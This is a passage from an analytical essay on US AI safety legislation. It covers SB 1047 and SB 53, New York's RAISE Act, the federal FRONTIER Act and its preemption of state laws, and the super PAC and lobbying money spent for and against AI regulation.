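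Each of these changes can also be sensible. A legislature may want a trial period for an untested rule, or may not want to pay for an office before it has enough work. The motive is rarely clear from the text alone, so it helps to know who asked for a change and what they did once they got it.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology. The division was to receive developers' yearly certifications of compliance, issue guidance and charge fees. Developers who lied to it would have risked prosecution for perjury.

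Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the Division that July. It argued that the state should hold companies responsible for the results of their safety plans and not prescribe the details in such a new field. In August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the Division and the perjury penalty. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The Attorney General could no longer seek civil penalties before a model had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

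The final text still included a limited body, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It would have approved regulations that another state agency wrote, including updates to the definition of a covered model and rules for yearly outside audits. Anthropic's objection was reasonable because California would have struggled to hire people who could evaluate frontier models. The limit on penalties looks more like a concession, because it weakened enforcement no matter who was in charge.

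Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and many investors still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". Wiener had given up the regulator to satisfy critics at one veto point, but this did not commit the governor at the next. Moe's bargain is worse for sponsors when they must deal with veto holders one after another, because each can demand a new concession.

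Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less from the start, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It created no new regulator. Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million for a $500 million training run.

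An emergency office is a sensible place to send an urgent report, but it isn't staffed to judge whether a safety plan is good. SB 53 also doesn't let any state agency set minimum standards for the plans. The Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the law's definitions. One version of the bill required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Voluntary audits returned a year later in SB 813.

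New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), by contrast, gained an office late in the process. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. When Bores later ran for Congress, an industry-funded super PAC opposed him. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but it did not create a specialist office to apply the rules.

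Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that the legislature passed in early 2026. New York governors often do this, and it gives them much more influence over a bill than they would have if they could only sign or veto it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, brought much of the text into line with SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and collect its costs from developers. Developers still have to report incidents within 72 hours.

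The lower fines and the dropped ban were concessions, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. But the new office doesn't look like a crippled agency. It sits within a regulator that supervises banks and insurers and is used to demanding documents from powerful companies. It also has its own source of funding and the power to update the rules. Over ten years it might achieve more than a ban that the Attorney General would have had to enforce without expert help.

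### The federal proposal in June and July

The June draft would have given CAISI a legal basis. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes a fairly complete agency. The July bill replaced that agency with a new official.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Office** | CAISI, formally established in the Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; no mention of CAISI |
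| **Who appoints the head** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| **Money** | $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers | No authorisation; fees only for the cost of registering developers |
| **Deadlines** | Developers report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Developers report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; three sets of rules due in 180 days |
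| **Enforcement** | Fines up to $1 million a day; federal and state attorneys general can sue | The same, plus emergency orders with fines up to $10 million a day and prison for willful violations |
| **State laws** | Preempts laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Preempts new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

Most opponents of the June draft wanted stricter rules or feared it would override state laws. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation among its critics, and two industry associations among its supporters. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group complained that the draft did too little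 about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some on the right also objected, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Several July changes answered these critics. Faster incident reports and the power to suspend a model made the bill stronger. Moe's account of concessions would not lead us to expect this, because he assumes that sponsors make concessions to win votes from people who want a weaker agency. Here a sponsor also had to win over people who thought the agency was too weak.

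The emergency power has limits that protect developers. A first, provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, five days remain to issue the final order. A Secretary who misses that deadline can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

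Short limits are reasonable for a power to shut down part of a company, and in return the bill generally prevents courts from suspending a provisional order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from improvised bans, but if the procedure fails, officials have no legal alternative. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants officials to have tools they can use before a catastrophe is imminent.

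The July bill also changed which companies each duty covers. The June version required an IVO for every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July version required one only for "very large" developers, meaning those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Per year, that revenue threshold is about three times as high as June's. Smaller developers no longer have the most expensive duty, but they need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. The threshold for publishing a plan fell to $50 million in revenue over three years, for companies that had also spent $1 billion on AI.

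This division into tiers is mostly a reasonable correction, but it has an odd gap. A laboratory that raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing would not meet the revenue test for either tier. If it also kept its models to itself, it would have few obligations to the government beyond reporting incidents.

Another clause lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Officials might need to raise them because, as Dean Ball warned, fixed thresholds gradually catch ordinary companies. But developers also learn to get dangerous abilities out of less computing power, and then officials would need to lower the thresholds. The bill even requires the Under Secretary to consider such advances in efficiency. An industry lobbyist could have asked for the restriction, or a drafter could have considered only the risk of setting thresholds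 too low.

The July bill entirely dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, which promised reinstatement and double back pay to employees punished for reporting violations of federal AI law. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects to the omission but considers the July bill better overall. The bill does set up a confidential channel through which the public can report incidents, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. An employee could use it, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for doing so.

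### An office in the definitions

The July bill creates its main office in a single line of its definitions section. That line gives the new official's title and leaves the appointment to the Secretary of Commerce. The rest of the bill gives this Under Secretary nearly all the duties it creates, including writing the minimum requirements for safety plans, licensing and supervising the IVOs, reviewing incident reports, registering developers, and settling disputes over what companies may black out of their public reports.

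A developer could argue in court that Congress never properly created the post. The US Constitution requires Senate confirmation for senior officers, but it lets Congress allow department heads to appoint "inferior" ones, who work under a superior's direction. Other under secretaries of commerce do need Senate confirmation, but the challenge would probably fail. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted that the health secretary could appoint the members of an expert panel, although it had to infer that power from several older provisions. A line stating who makes the appointment is clearer than those provisions were.

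Appointment by the Secretary also predates July, and it helps supporters because no senator can hold up the nomination. But the Secretary can also appoint a loyalist or leave the post empty. The bill sets no appointment date, qualifications or fixed term.

The lack of resources is a bigger problem. The June draft let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale, which matters because frontier developers are competing for the same people. The July bill omits this. The June draft also included $100 million. Trahan's office put CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million, though the Associated Press later reported $10 million. The new office would have no authorised sum.

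The agency would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to issue rules on safety plans, on IVOs, and on which changes to a model or plan count as significant. If the Secretary takes 60 days to find and appoint someone, and the public gets 60 days to comment on the drafts, the new head has 60 days left to hire staff, write all three sets of rules and answer the comments. A court can order a late agency to finish, but it will often allow more time. An agency that rushes to meet the deadline makes its rules easier to challenge. Moe would recognise the deadline as a rule meant for reluctant officials that also makes the job harder for willing ones.

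The committee system is the likelier cause of this, since nothing suggests that an opponent demanded any of it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft covered so much that up to eight House committees could have claimed it, so its drafters divided it into separate bills. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. CAISI falls under the Science Committee, which on June 25 approved Obernolte's separate bill to put the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation.

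On this reading, the money and staff are in one bill and the powers are in another. Obernolte told Saxena that Congress could combine the pieces in December. If it doesn't, the FRONTIER Act could pass alone and create an office without a budget. Even if both bills pass, the July text doesn't require the Under Secretary to use the center's staff.

The July text also shows signs of haste. It defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are in numbered paragraphs and have no subsection (l). Judges usually forgive such slips. The sponsors could fix the whole problem with a page that establishes the office, authorises its funds, and requires it to work with CAISI. An opponent could defend each omission as a way to keep the bill short. By late August other members wanted additions of their own. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add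 AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach.

### The price of preemption

The technology industry stood to gain preemption of state laws from the proposal. The June version would have blocked those that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it and warned that companies would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

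The July version covers less than the June draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists its targets as SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply general laws on fraud or civil rights. In exchange for this concession to the states, the bill dropped the three-year limit, which was a concession to industry. States could have expected their powers back in 2029 or 2030 under the June draft, but under the July bill they would need a new act of Congress to regain them.

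The clause has two further problems. First, it forbids states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers, and lawyers could argue for years over whether a duty that existed before the federal act counts as new. Second, if such duties do count as new, the state laws would stop applying as soon as the act took effect, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans, so there might be no binding rule at either level in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state rule stand until its federal replacement began to operate. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises the worse possibility that a court strikes down the federal scheme after it has displaced the state laws.

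On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would displace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Three other House members had meanwhile published an outline of their own proposal, the SAFE AI Act.

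Trahan had released no bill text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so nobody could yet check whether the new version would properly establish the Under Secretary's office, fund it, or set a date for the first IVO license. Each of these would help the office more than a tougher preemption clause.

After the election, House Democrats no longer need Republican votes in their own chamber, so Trahan can withdraw the concessions she made in July. But Senate Democrats will still be four votes short of 60, and the bill will still need President Trump's signature. His administration wants state AI laws removed, and he has already moved against them without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The president and the four senators whose votes Democrats need could ask for full preemption again, or for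 something worse instead.

A federal floor also requires someone to decide which state laws exceed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report an incident but fines them $10 million for hiding one, while the federal act gives them 72 hours and fines them $1 million. The state law then has a weaker deadline but a stronger penalty. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, so a developer facing the $10 million fine would have a strong reason to sue.

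## Campaign money and pressure on the body's sponsors

If no legislator is willing to sponsor a bill, its opponents don't have to bargain over the text.

The cryptocurrency industry tried this in the 2024 elections through Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favor regulation the industry dislikes, and giving money to actual or potential allies in both parties. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate's banking committee. Both candidates lost. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*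 (2026) reports that Fairshake spent $200 million in all, and that a major bill on stablecoins, digital coins whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar, later became law.

Porter was in a crowded primary and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won easily, so both might have lost anyway. But the money could still worry their colleagues without proof that it had decided the races.

Suppose fifty members of Congress are willing to sponsor a bill creating the fictional Frontier Inspection Board, and a political committee has $40 million, enough to spend $8 million against each of five members. If it chose its targets at random, each member would face a one-in-ten risk, which many would accept. If it instead promises to attack whoever introduces the bill, the first sponsor can expect $8 million in hostile ads and the other 49 very little. All fifty would then rather wait for someone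 else to go first, and the committee may never have to spend anything.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the AI industry's version of Fairshake, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White's site, calls it an explicit copy of Fairshake and notes that the two share a strategist. The main committee collects the money and passes much of it to two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. In the second quarter of 2026, it gave each $10 million and kept $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A nonprofit, Build American AI, pays for advertising about legislation and does not have to disclose its donors.

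Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the committee $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million as an individual, though news reports often treat the committee as OpenAI's. Smaller supporters include the AI company Perplexity, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway.

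Leading the Future says it wants one national framework for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that when the group launched, its leaders Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt promised a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation. Vlasto denies that the group opposes state laws as such. He told CNBC that it supports New York's RAISE Act, the safety law that Governor Hochul had weakened before signing. The group had objected to the stronger version and to one of the people who wrote it.

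The super PAC's ads do not always mention AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes one that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and referred only to investment in American technology. This makes it hard to interpret a victory as voter support for the super PAC's AI policy. Working with both parties has also drawn criticism. In Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, an unnamed person familiar with Trump's thinking calls the industry's hiring of Vlasto, who had worked for Schumer, "a slap in the face".

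### The race in New York

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In one ad, it said he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and "crush innovation". Think Big spent just over $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. On June 23, 2026, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won the Democratic primary with 39% of the vote.

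*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure of $19 million for Bores, which covers pro-safety super PACs generally, not only Public First's. Sledge, using federal election records, finds that the two networks spent $21.3 million combined. That is about $2 million less than the sum of the $8 million and $15 million figures, perhaps because some of the money paid for things the records don't list as spending for or against a candidate.

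It is hard to say what the $8 million achieved. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). After winning, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. He had been the favorite, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. With that added to the $8 million, the outside money for and against Bores was roughly equal.

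The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin supported Bores, but seven months before the vote Weigel (2025) had also written, in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Bores was far behind the leading candidates and that the attack had boosted his campaign.

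The result was less of a failure as deterrence, though. The legislator who led the fight for the law lost, while one who co-sponsored it won. An ambitious politician could reasonably conclude that voting for AI regulation is safe but being the lead sponsor is risky. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Bores disputed that it had worked. "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them," he said in his concession speech (WYSU, 2026), and he claimed they had learned how ready people were to push back.

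Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the race. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results and the totals

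According to a Bloomberg count published by NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported (85%) won seats in Congress, as did 10 of the 17 Public First supported (59%). Two of the 48 races were still undecided at the time.

Leading the Future's largest bet on a contested seat was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

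Published spending totals for the election range from $44 million to $117 million, mostly because they have different dates and include different spending. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) and Stan both take their totals from Molly White's tracker, so they are the easiest to compare.

| Source | Period covered | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
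| CNBC | To the end of June | Both networks, on 40 House and Senate candidates | At least $44 million |
| Rogelberg | To late June | AI-related super PACs of all kinds | More than $50 million |
| Chenoweth | To mid-August | AI-focused committees, federal races only | $55.5 million |
| Sledge | Primaries only | Both networks | $50.7 million |
| Stan | Whole election | AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
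| NDTV Profit | Whole election | At least $54 million for Leading the Future, plus $63 million that Public First reports for itself | At least $117 million |

Of the last two totals, $79 million is the better figure for money spent on congressional seats, and $117 million is closer to what the two networks spent altogether. Public First's own figure may include spending that a count of congressional races leaves out, such as advertising by its nonprofit. Leading the Future's $54 million also seems to cover more than Congress. The network spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election, which leaves some $17 million. More than $2 million of that went to the race for governor of Florida, and staff, polling and consultants presumably account for part of the rest.

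Fundraising claims need similar care. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but its committees had raised $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed. Some of the difference may have gone to the nonprofit, and some, like Brockman's second gift, never arrived.

### Why win rates say little about influence

A committee that had no effect could have matched Leading the Future's result. If it backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance, we would expect 38 of the first group and four of the second to win without its help. That total of 42 wins out of 48 is one more than Leading the Future's candidates had.

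Those chances are invented, but Leading the Future did choose many safe seats. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group's first three winners, in the March primaries, were all Republicans in Republican seats. The group then announced $1.5 million for three more Republican candidates, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News. Kovacevich says AI committees usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

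Spending money on primaries in safe seats makes sense because the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, and a few hundred thousand dollars can make an unknown candidate known. The winner may be grateful for decades but may still disagree with the funders. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds become governor-elect of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails".

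Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it had less influence either. It backed several Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, which partly explains its losses. A fair comparison would need pairs of similar candidates in similar districts, with only one in each pair receiving AI money, but committees don't choose candidates at random.

Deterrence is even harder to measure, because when a threat works there is no contest to study. If ten legislators plan safety bills and eight drop them after seeing an attack on a colleague, the public sees only the two who went ahead and may conclude that the threat failed. Researchers could instead compare who introduces AI bills before and after an attack, and check whether legislators in vulnerable seats stop first.

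The evidence so far points against a general retreat by legislators. In July, a month after Bores lost, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary for the state Senate after months of publicly defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. But Obernolte's bill also offered industry the preemption it wanted, so he had less to fear than Bores did. These examples also leave out any legislators who decided to work on something else.

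### What the voters wanted

AI money largely disappeared from contested races in the autumn, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that it bought the industry safety from regulation. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent its $10 million mostly on safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Public First also largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. In July its leader, Brad Carson, had talked of entering 50 to 60 races.

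Leading the Future gives a more flattering explanation, that money is more effective in primaries. That is probably true, but by the autumn its help was also embarrassing some candidates, such as Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

The exit polls support the view that voters had turned against the industry. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters in NBC's poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Two-thirds in the same poll said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed data centers in their own communities.

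Yet only 3% of respondents in an NBC poll shortly before the election named data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The results are compatible, since a voter can name several major factors but only one top issue. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centers too.

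Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of support for an AI safety body. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centers in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Opposition to data centers correlated with support for Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Congress could satisfy many of these voters with a law on water and electricity that doesn't address the testing of AI models.

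Fairshake's own record has also become less frightening to legislators. It spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, including $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Brown won anyway, so legislators who remember his 2024 defeat now also have to consider his return.

The money, then, did not give the industry voters or a Congress willing to leave it alone, but it may have bought help in blocking particular bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The industry would need 60 votes to pass a law it prefers, but a friendly senator could supply one of the 41 needed to block a law it opposes.

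### Public First by the same standard

Public First has much the same structure as its rival. Its main organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, with one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. It offers sponsors of AI laws some assurance that someone will pay to defend them, though even with $15 million it couldn't prevent Bores's defeat.

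Public First is the less open of the two about its money. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and most of what is known about Anthropic's gifts comes from the company. Anthropic had given $20 million by early July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised, which suggests a second gift of about the same size. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million.

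Anthropic says its money may be used only for public education about AI, not for elections. That condition limits election spending less than it seems to. If a group planned to spend $20 million on education and $20 million on elections, a donor who paid for all the education would free the other donors' money for elections.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals. This doesn't make its policy wrong, any more than Andreessen's investments make his wrong. But Wiener and Rutinel might have won without Carson, and his description of the November results as "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation deserves as much suspicion as a boast from Leading the Future.

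Supporters of regulation have also begun to punish opponents. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed in June to counter Leading the Future, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, and both lost. If this continues, legislators could face attacks for blocking an AI safety body as well as for proposing one.

### Lobbyists and subpoenas

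Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to legislators directly, which attracts far less attention. Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying for 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Think Big spent more on stopping Bores than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Full totals for 2026 are not yet available because companies' last quarterly reports for that year aren't due until January 2027.

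These figures are a poor measure of the pressure on any one bill. Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each, and much of Meta's $26 million probably went to lobbying on privacy, child safety and other subjects. The federal totals also exclude advertising and the lobbying of state governments, which have passed most of the AI laws.

OpenAI put legal pressure on advocacy groups in 2025. While Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing to stop its restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits, several of which had criticised the company. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Calvin at his home in August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, which Encode supported. OpenAI sought his private messages about the bill, among other things. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small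 watchdog, said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding it and whether Musk was involved. He called such subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project replied that they had no money from Musk, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that it didn't look great.

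Kwon's explanation covers the questions about funding reasonably well, since Musk had given $10 million to another of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. It doesn't explain nearly as well why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. Whatever the motive, a demand like this is a much heavier burden on a small group than on OpenAI. A $50,000 legal bill would be trivial for OpenAI, but a group with three employees might have to let one of them go. The sponsor of a safety bill often depends on such groups for drafting and expert witnesses.

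## Overriding state bodies from the federal level

A company that defeats a safety bill in one state may face a similar one in the next. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted, in 40 states. The association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Even if opponents could win nine out of ten state contests, they would expect to lose five out of fifty, and if California was one of the five, most frontier developers would still have to comply. A federal law that displaced state AI laws would undo all five defeats at once and prevent new ones.

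The effect on developers depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A strong federal regulator could make up for the loss of state ones. But the United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, and CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. A federal law that only barred states from acting would therefore leave no specialised body with power over frontier developers.

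### The case for one national rule

Supporters of an override say that state laws impose conflicting duties, that complying with all of them costs too much, and that a few large states end up making rules for everyone.

Two duties conflict only if a company can't obey both. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's 15-day one, so the second law adds paperwork but doesn't create a conflict. CCIA writes that state requirements are diverging, but it doesn't name two laws that a company couldn't obey together. Such a pair could still appear, for example if one state required developers to publish full risk assessments and another forbade them to publish anything that would help an attacker.

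Most of the evidence on costs concerns laws much broader than a frontier safety law. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce employment in the state by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion. That law covered ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about hiring, lending or housing. A law that applies to five or six developers could not have a comparable effect on employment.

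The objection that a few states are setting national rules is harder to answer. Developers rarely train a separate model for California, so they tend to follow California's rules everywhere, and voters in Ohio have no say in who writes those rules. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, asked for a temporary override while Congress works on a lasting framework. An essay in Lawfare argues that state "experiments" with AI law are seldom real experiments, because laws without an expiry date tend to stay in force whether or not they work.

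This is a good argument for Congress to write national rules, but not for an override with no rules attached, which would take away Californian voters' say without giving Ohio voters any.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion over ten years, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5%, or about $660 billion, by 2035. The government usually collects 17.3% of GDP, so he calculates $114 billion in extra tax for 2035 and adds the smaller amounts for earlier years.

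The forecast covers everything Penn Wharton expects AI to add to the economy. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, which would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP in a country with state AI laws.

He is more careful with the other $39 billion, which the government would save on contracts for professional services. He assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. Productivity would rise by 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion in contracts is $39 billion. If preemption also raised the tax gain by 20%, instead of creating all of it, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion, a quarter of the headline figure. This smaller total still depends on the 20% assumption, for which he offers no evidence.

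Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled mainly because he switched to a different growth forecast, not because he had new information about state laws. Neither version subtracts the cost of any harm that state laws might prevent. Complying with many different laws does cost companies money and would probably lead some to delay products, but these calculations don't show how large those effects are.

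### The ten-year moratorium

An act of Congress is the strongest way to override state law, because courts must apply it even where a state objects. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. They put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but may contain only budget measures.

Senator Ted Cruz rewrote his version to address this restriction after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what such a bill may contain, raised concerns, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank. He tied the ban more closely to a federal program that pays states to expand high-speed internet access. The bill added $500 million to the program, but the think tank argued that a state that kept its AI laws would probably have put its share of the program's full $42.5 billion at risk.

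*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, objected that the moratorium would replace state laws "with nothing". It also warned that the wording was broad enough to block lawsuits over fraud or wrongful death involving an AI system.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote understates support for preemption, since Cruz also voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly lost. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that a new moratorium would realistically have to come with some substantive federal AI policy. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 offered that kind of exchange.

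### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, and, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) points out, the order doesn't invalidate any. It tells federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways, which the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out:

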